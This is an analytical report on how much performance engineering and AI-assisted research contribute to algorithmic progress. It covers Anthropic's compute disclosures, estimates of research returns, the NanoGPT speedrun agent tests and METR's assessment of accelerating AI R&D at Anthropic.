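Performance engineering might therefore explain a tenth to a quarter of the fall in a typical year, if engineers keep finding speedups of 1.25x to 2x. This is a guess, because nobody has published a breakdown. The estimate also includes work by human engineers, so AI-written code explains less.

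### What Anthropic has disclosed about its own models

AI companies rarely reveal how many operations they use for training. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that were the most capable of their time. Kaplan wrote that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to the growth in model capabilities in recent years, but still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

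凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports similar remarks by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who said that outsiders have generally overestimated the computing power behind Claude.

This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's description of AI progress as "dominated by scale". Cunningham and colleagues explain that outsiders usually measure algorithmic progress as a residual, the growth in ability that they cannot attribute to growth in training compute. Suppose a developer's new model improves on its last one by the equivalent of a 12-fold increase in effective compute. If outsiders think the developer used four times as much training compute as before, they attribute the remaining 3x to algorithms. If the developer really used only twice as much, algorithms contributed 6x. If outsiders overestimated training compute by the same factor every year, the error would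 cancel out when comparing one year with the next.

The disclosure covers most Claude models, so there may be exceptions. In the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform*, a commenter replying to backslashN (2026) thinks Anthropic's largest models may well have used more. McCandlish also said that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so its figures may not be typical.

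Kaplan's article also plots pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Like the operation count, a given run's final loss would be the same whether the code was slow or fast. Kaplan's evidence therefore supports the view that software drives AI progress, but it cannot show how much performance engineering contributed.

McCandlish expects progress to accelerate as AI systems take over more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't grow much. Whether progress accelerates depends largely on the returns parameter r.

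### Estimates of the returns to research

A software feedback loop can keep accelerating only if r is above 1. The growth rates of software efficiency and research input, which determine r, are both uncertain. The table shows how much r changes with the efficiency estimate if research input doubles every year.

| Source of the efficiency estimate | Yearly gain | r if research input doubles every year |
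|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2.8x | 1.5 |
| Ho and colleagues, main estimate | 6x | 2.6 |
| Ho and colleagues, full range | 1x to 50x | 0 to 5.6 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, small training runs | about 1.35x | 0.4 |

If research input quadrupled every year instead, every value of r would be half as large. Developers do not publish good records of their research input, which includes both people and computing power for experiments.

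Published estimates of r have the same weakness. Whitfill and Wu cite a 2024 study by Ege Erdil and colleagues that compared the returns to research in several areas of software. They conclude from it that returns high enough for an intelligence explosion are possible, but that the evidence is imperfect and differs between areas. Tadepalli's main estimate for efficiency, 1.07, is so close to the threshold that a small error in either growth rate would move it across.

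These estimates mostly measure efficiency in operations, so they are weak evidence about the returns to performance engineering. Those returns could be high while a company's code is wasteful, but they must fall towards zero as the code approaches the hardware bound.

### Algorithms that work better at larger scale

The table's low value of r for small training runs comes from a finding that some algorithms help large runs much more than small ones. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without particular improvements and compared how many operations each version needed to reach the same quality.

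Most of the improvements gave less than 2x each. Together, they made a modern Transformer, the design behind today's language models, 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the design that came before it. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7x, so their effects partly overlapped. Including published estimates for better training data, mixture-of-experts designs and better ways of dividing text into tokens still gave a total of less than 100x. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had estimated 22,000x for the same period.

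Gundlach and colleagues explain most of the difference by scale. In their experiments, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9x to 29x as they raised the quality that both had to reach. This happens when the two designs improve with training at different rates. If each model's loss falls in proportion to a power of its training operations C, with exponent α₁ for the old design and α₂ for the new one, then:

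efficiency gain is proportional to C^(α₂/α₁ − 1)

If α₂ is 1.25 times α₁, for example, a training run 1,000 times as large makes the gain 5.6 times as large, even with no new discoveries.

Gundlach and colleagues extend their curves to about 10²² operations, the training compute for 2023 according to the trend among notable models, and get a total gain of 3,360x since 2012. The switch from LSTMs to early Transformers accounts for 352x, and a better balance between model size and training data accounts for 3.7x. Together, these two changes make up 88% of the total gain, measured in doublings.

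That extrapolates far beyond the experiments, in which the largest Transformer had only 29 million parameters. A small error in either exponent would change the 352x figure considerably. *Algorithmic progress in language models* also looked for changes in these exponents and found almost none. But it fitted curves to published models, which differ in many ways at once, so controlled experiments are better evidence on this question.

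Dependence on scale weakens a feedback loop that has to run on a fixed stock of chips. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if the developer has enough training compute to exploit them. Automated researchers could then discover many better algorithms, but AI would hardly improve until the developer got more chips.

Faster code helps a little here, because it fits more operations into the same training run. If α₂ is again 1.25 times α₁, a 1.25x speedup in training code makes the newer design's efficiency gain about 6% larger, in addition to the benefit of the extra training.

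Davidson replied to the argument about scale in November 2026. Davidson agrees that it inflates estimates of r, but expects the effect to be small because AI companies probably compare each new model with the previous one, and training runs grow only a few-fold in between. An example with invented numbers shows the correction:

| | Usual comparison | Comparison at constant scale |
|---|---|---|
| Operations used with the 2026 algorithms | 3 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
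| Operations the 2025 algorithms would need for the same result | 10²⁶ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Measured gain | 3.3x | 2.5x |

The reply is more convincing against estimates from inside companies than against academic estimates, which often compare methods many years apart. Even Davidson's modest correction, from 3.3x to 2.5x, could matter. It reduces the number of doublings by about a quarter, and the same reduction would lower an r of 1.3 to about 1. Davidson asks AI companies to publish the comparisons needed to settle the question.

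### Whether AI labour can replace computing power

An r above 1 is not enough if experiments run short of computing power. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how easily labour can replace computing power, using 27 data points, one per company per year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

They assumed that each company chose the cheapest mix of researchers and computing power. As computing became cheaper relative to wages, companies used more of it per employee. How strongly they responded reveals σ, the elasticity of substitution:

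ln(research compute per employee) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

If wages double relative to the price of compute, compute per employee rises about sixfold when σ is 2.58 but only 1.4-fold when σ is 0.5.

| | Researchers need computing power | Researchers need experiments near the size of the largest models |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of σ | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Standard error, allowing for uncertain data | 0.66 | 0.42 |
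| What it implies | labour can easily replace compute | labour can hardly replace experiments at all |

The results differ because operations became cheap compared with researchers, while an experiment near the frontier became expensive. The price of a single operation fell steeply, but the largest models grew even faster. In the economic model, σ cannot be negative, so Whitfill and Wu treat the −0.10 as roughly zero.

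Chance alone does not explain the disagreement, because the estimates of 2.58 and −0.10 stay on opposite sides of 1 even when each is moved two standard errors toward it. The answer depends on whether experiments have to grow with the largest models, and the data are not enough to settle that.

The data are also weak. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute in most years, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. The second calculation needs the number of possible frontier experiments, but this assumption keeps that number constant. The staff numbers include people who do no research, and some of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites.

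Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of compute from rental rates and chip specifications. Code that doubled utilisation would halve the real cost of an experiment without changing that price, so their study provides no direct evidence about performance engineering. The study also predates most AI research assistance, and it assumes that AI contributed no research labour before 2025.

### People and agents in the NanoGPT speedrun

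Public contests show more closely how research effort speeds up training. In the full NanoGPT speedrun, 82 records between May 2024 and April 2026 cut the time to train a small language model on eight H100 chips from about 45 minutes to under two. Both faster kernels and better training methods can lower the time.

An April 2026 analysis in METR's *Notes* classified the contributions of people and agents. METR credits people with a 33x speedup, although at least one of the later records came from an AI system. Early contestants mostly borrowed known techniques, while later ones increasingly invented their own. METR later estimated that an original change took about eight times as much effort per 1% of speedup as a borrowed one.

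METR has also used the contest to compare spending on people with spending on agents. It defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and a human researcher would achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better buy only below that budget. METR estimated from interviews with two leading contestants that a person needs about 16 hours, costing roughly $2,500, to make training 1% faster.

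METR then had six models try to improve on the 78th record, which was about 86 seconds. Each had a budget of up to $10,000 for running the model and its experiments. The table shows the results for four of them after METR retimed their solutions.

| Model | Confirmed speedup | Part of it that the contest's maintainer would accept | Expenditure horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | about 1.5% | about 60% | $3,300 |
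| GPT-5.5 | about 1% | about 50% | $2,300 |
| GPT-5 | none | – | $0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | none | – | $0 |

The horizons depend heavily on the cost of human work. If the human work for a 1% gain costs $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon falls to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. METR also thinks its set-up was inefficient, because experiments used 70–90% of the money in most runs.

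Most of the agents' improvements came from adjusting the training schedule and similar settings. The clearest example of performance engineering was GPT-5.5's rewrite of the code that feeds data to the chips. GPT-5.5 found the problem by timing each training step, and its fix saved about 0.4%. The maintainer called the fix the "coolest one" of the batch, but described the agents' other work as mostly "fiddling with knobs".

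So the contest can separate performance engineering from other research, at least for individual changes, and AI contributed little in this test. The result is already dated because newer models are much stronger. The test also measured agents working alone, and a person working with an agent might do better than either alone.

The speedrun also shows how hard it is to estimate r. From January 2025 to April 2026, training became about 2.3 times as fast, and the cost of each further 1% hardly changed. If improvements do not get harder to find, β in the growth model is close to zero and r is enormous. But total human effort since the contest began rose about fivefold over the same months, from roughly $50,000 to $250,000. Another common method compares the growth in speed with the growth in total effort:

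r ≈ ln(2.3) / ln(5) ≈ 0.5

The two methods should agree over a long enough period, but this one is short, and it is unclear how much research from before the contest should count as effort. METR itself doubts that the effort needed for a 1% gain would stay constant over a wider range.

### Signs of faster progress at Anthropic

The strongest evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research comes from inside Anthropic. A small METR team spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute and staff. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, summarises the main figures:

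| Question | METR's answer |
|---|---|
| How much faster is Anthropic improving its models on well-defined tasks? | about 2x |
| How much does this vary with the method of analysis? | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| What is the figure when other developers' models are included? | 1.4x |
| How much of the current acceleration is due to AI? | about 80%, tentatively |

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports an acceleration in AI R&D relative to the period from March 2024 to October 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

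Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. The 2x figure comes from benchmarks with clear answers, where AI progress tends to be fastest.

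Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what a doubled pace would mean for Anthropic's researchers. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Progress in capabilities comes from both software and training compute. If training compute grows no faster than before, software has to do more than double its pace:

required acceleration of software = 1 + 1 / (software's earlier share of progress)

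If software used to supply half of the progress, it now has to improve three times as fast, and if it supplied two thirds, 2.5 times. Cotra uses a range of 2x to 3x to allow for uncertainty. The next step assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally:

research output = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With computing power unchanged, making research two to three times as productive takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises the labour requirement to about 10x, because Anthropic has already used up some of the easier ideas. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12x from using internal models, which is close to Cotra's estimate, but people often misjudge how much AI helps them.

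The square-root formula sets σ to 1, which is generous. If σ were 0.5, with the same equal weights, research output could at most double. A real 2.5x acceleration of software, mostly from AI labour, would therefore be evidence that σ is above 0.5. METR's lowest figure, 1.1x, would fit either value.

METR's assessment covers AI assistance in general. Anthropic's models write code, analyse results and help plan experiments, and the published findings do not separate performance engineering from the rest. Cotra's formula does give a rough idea of what faster code could contribute by itself:

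| Speedup of all research code | Gain in research output if only experiments run faster | Gain if AI researchers do all the work and also run faster |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01x | 0.5% | 1% |
| 1.25x | 12% | 25% |
| 2.5x | 58% | 150% |

A program at 40% utilisation can run at most 2.5 times as fast. If people still do part of the research, the gain is between the values in the two columns. Savings of about 1%, like those Google has reported for whole systems, would barely change the pace of research. If Anthropic really has doubled its rate of progress, most of the increase probably came from other kinds of AI assistance.
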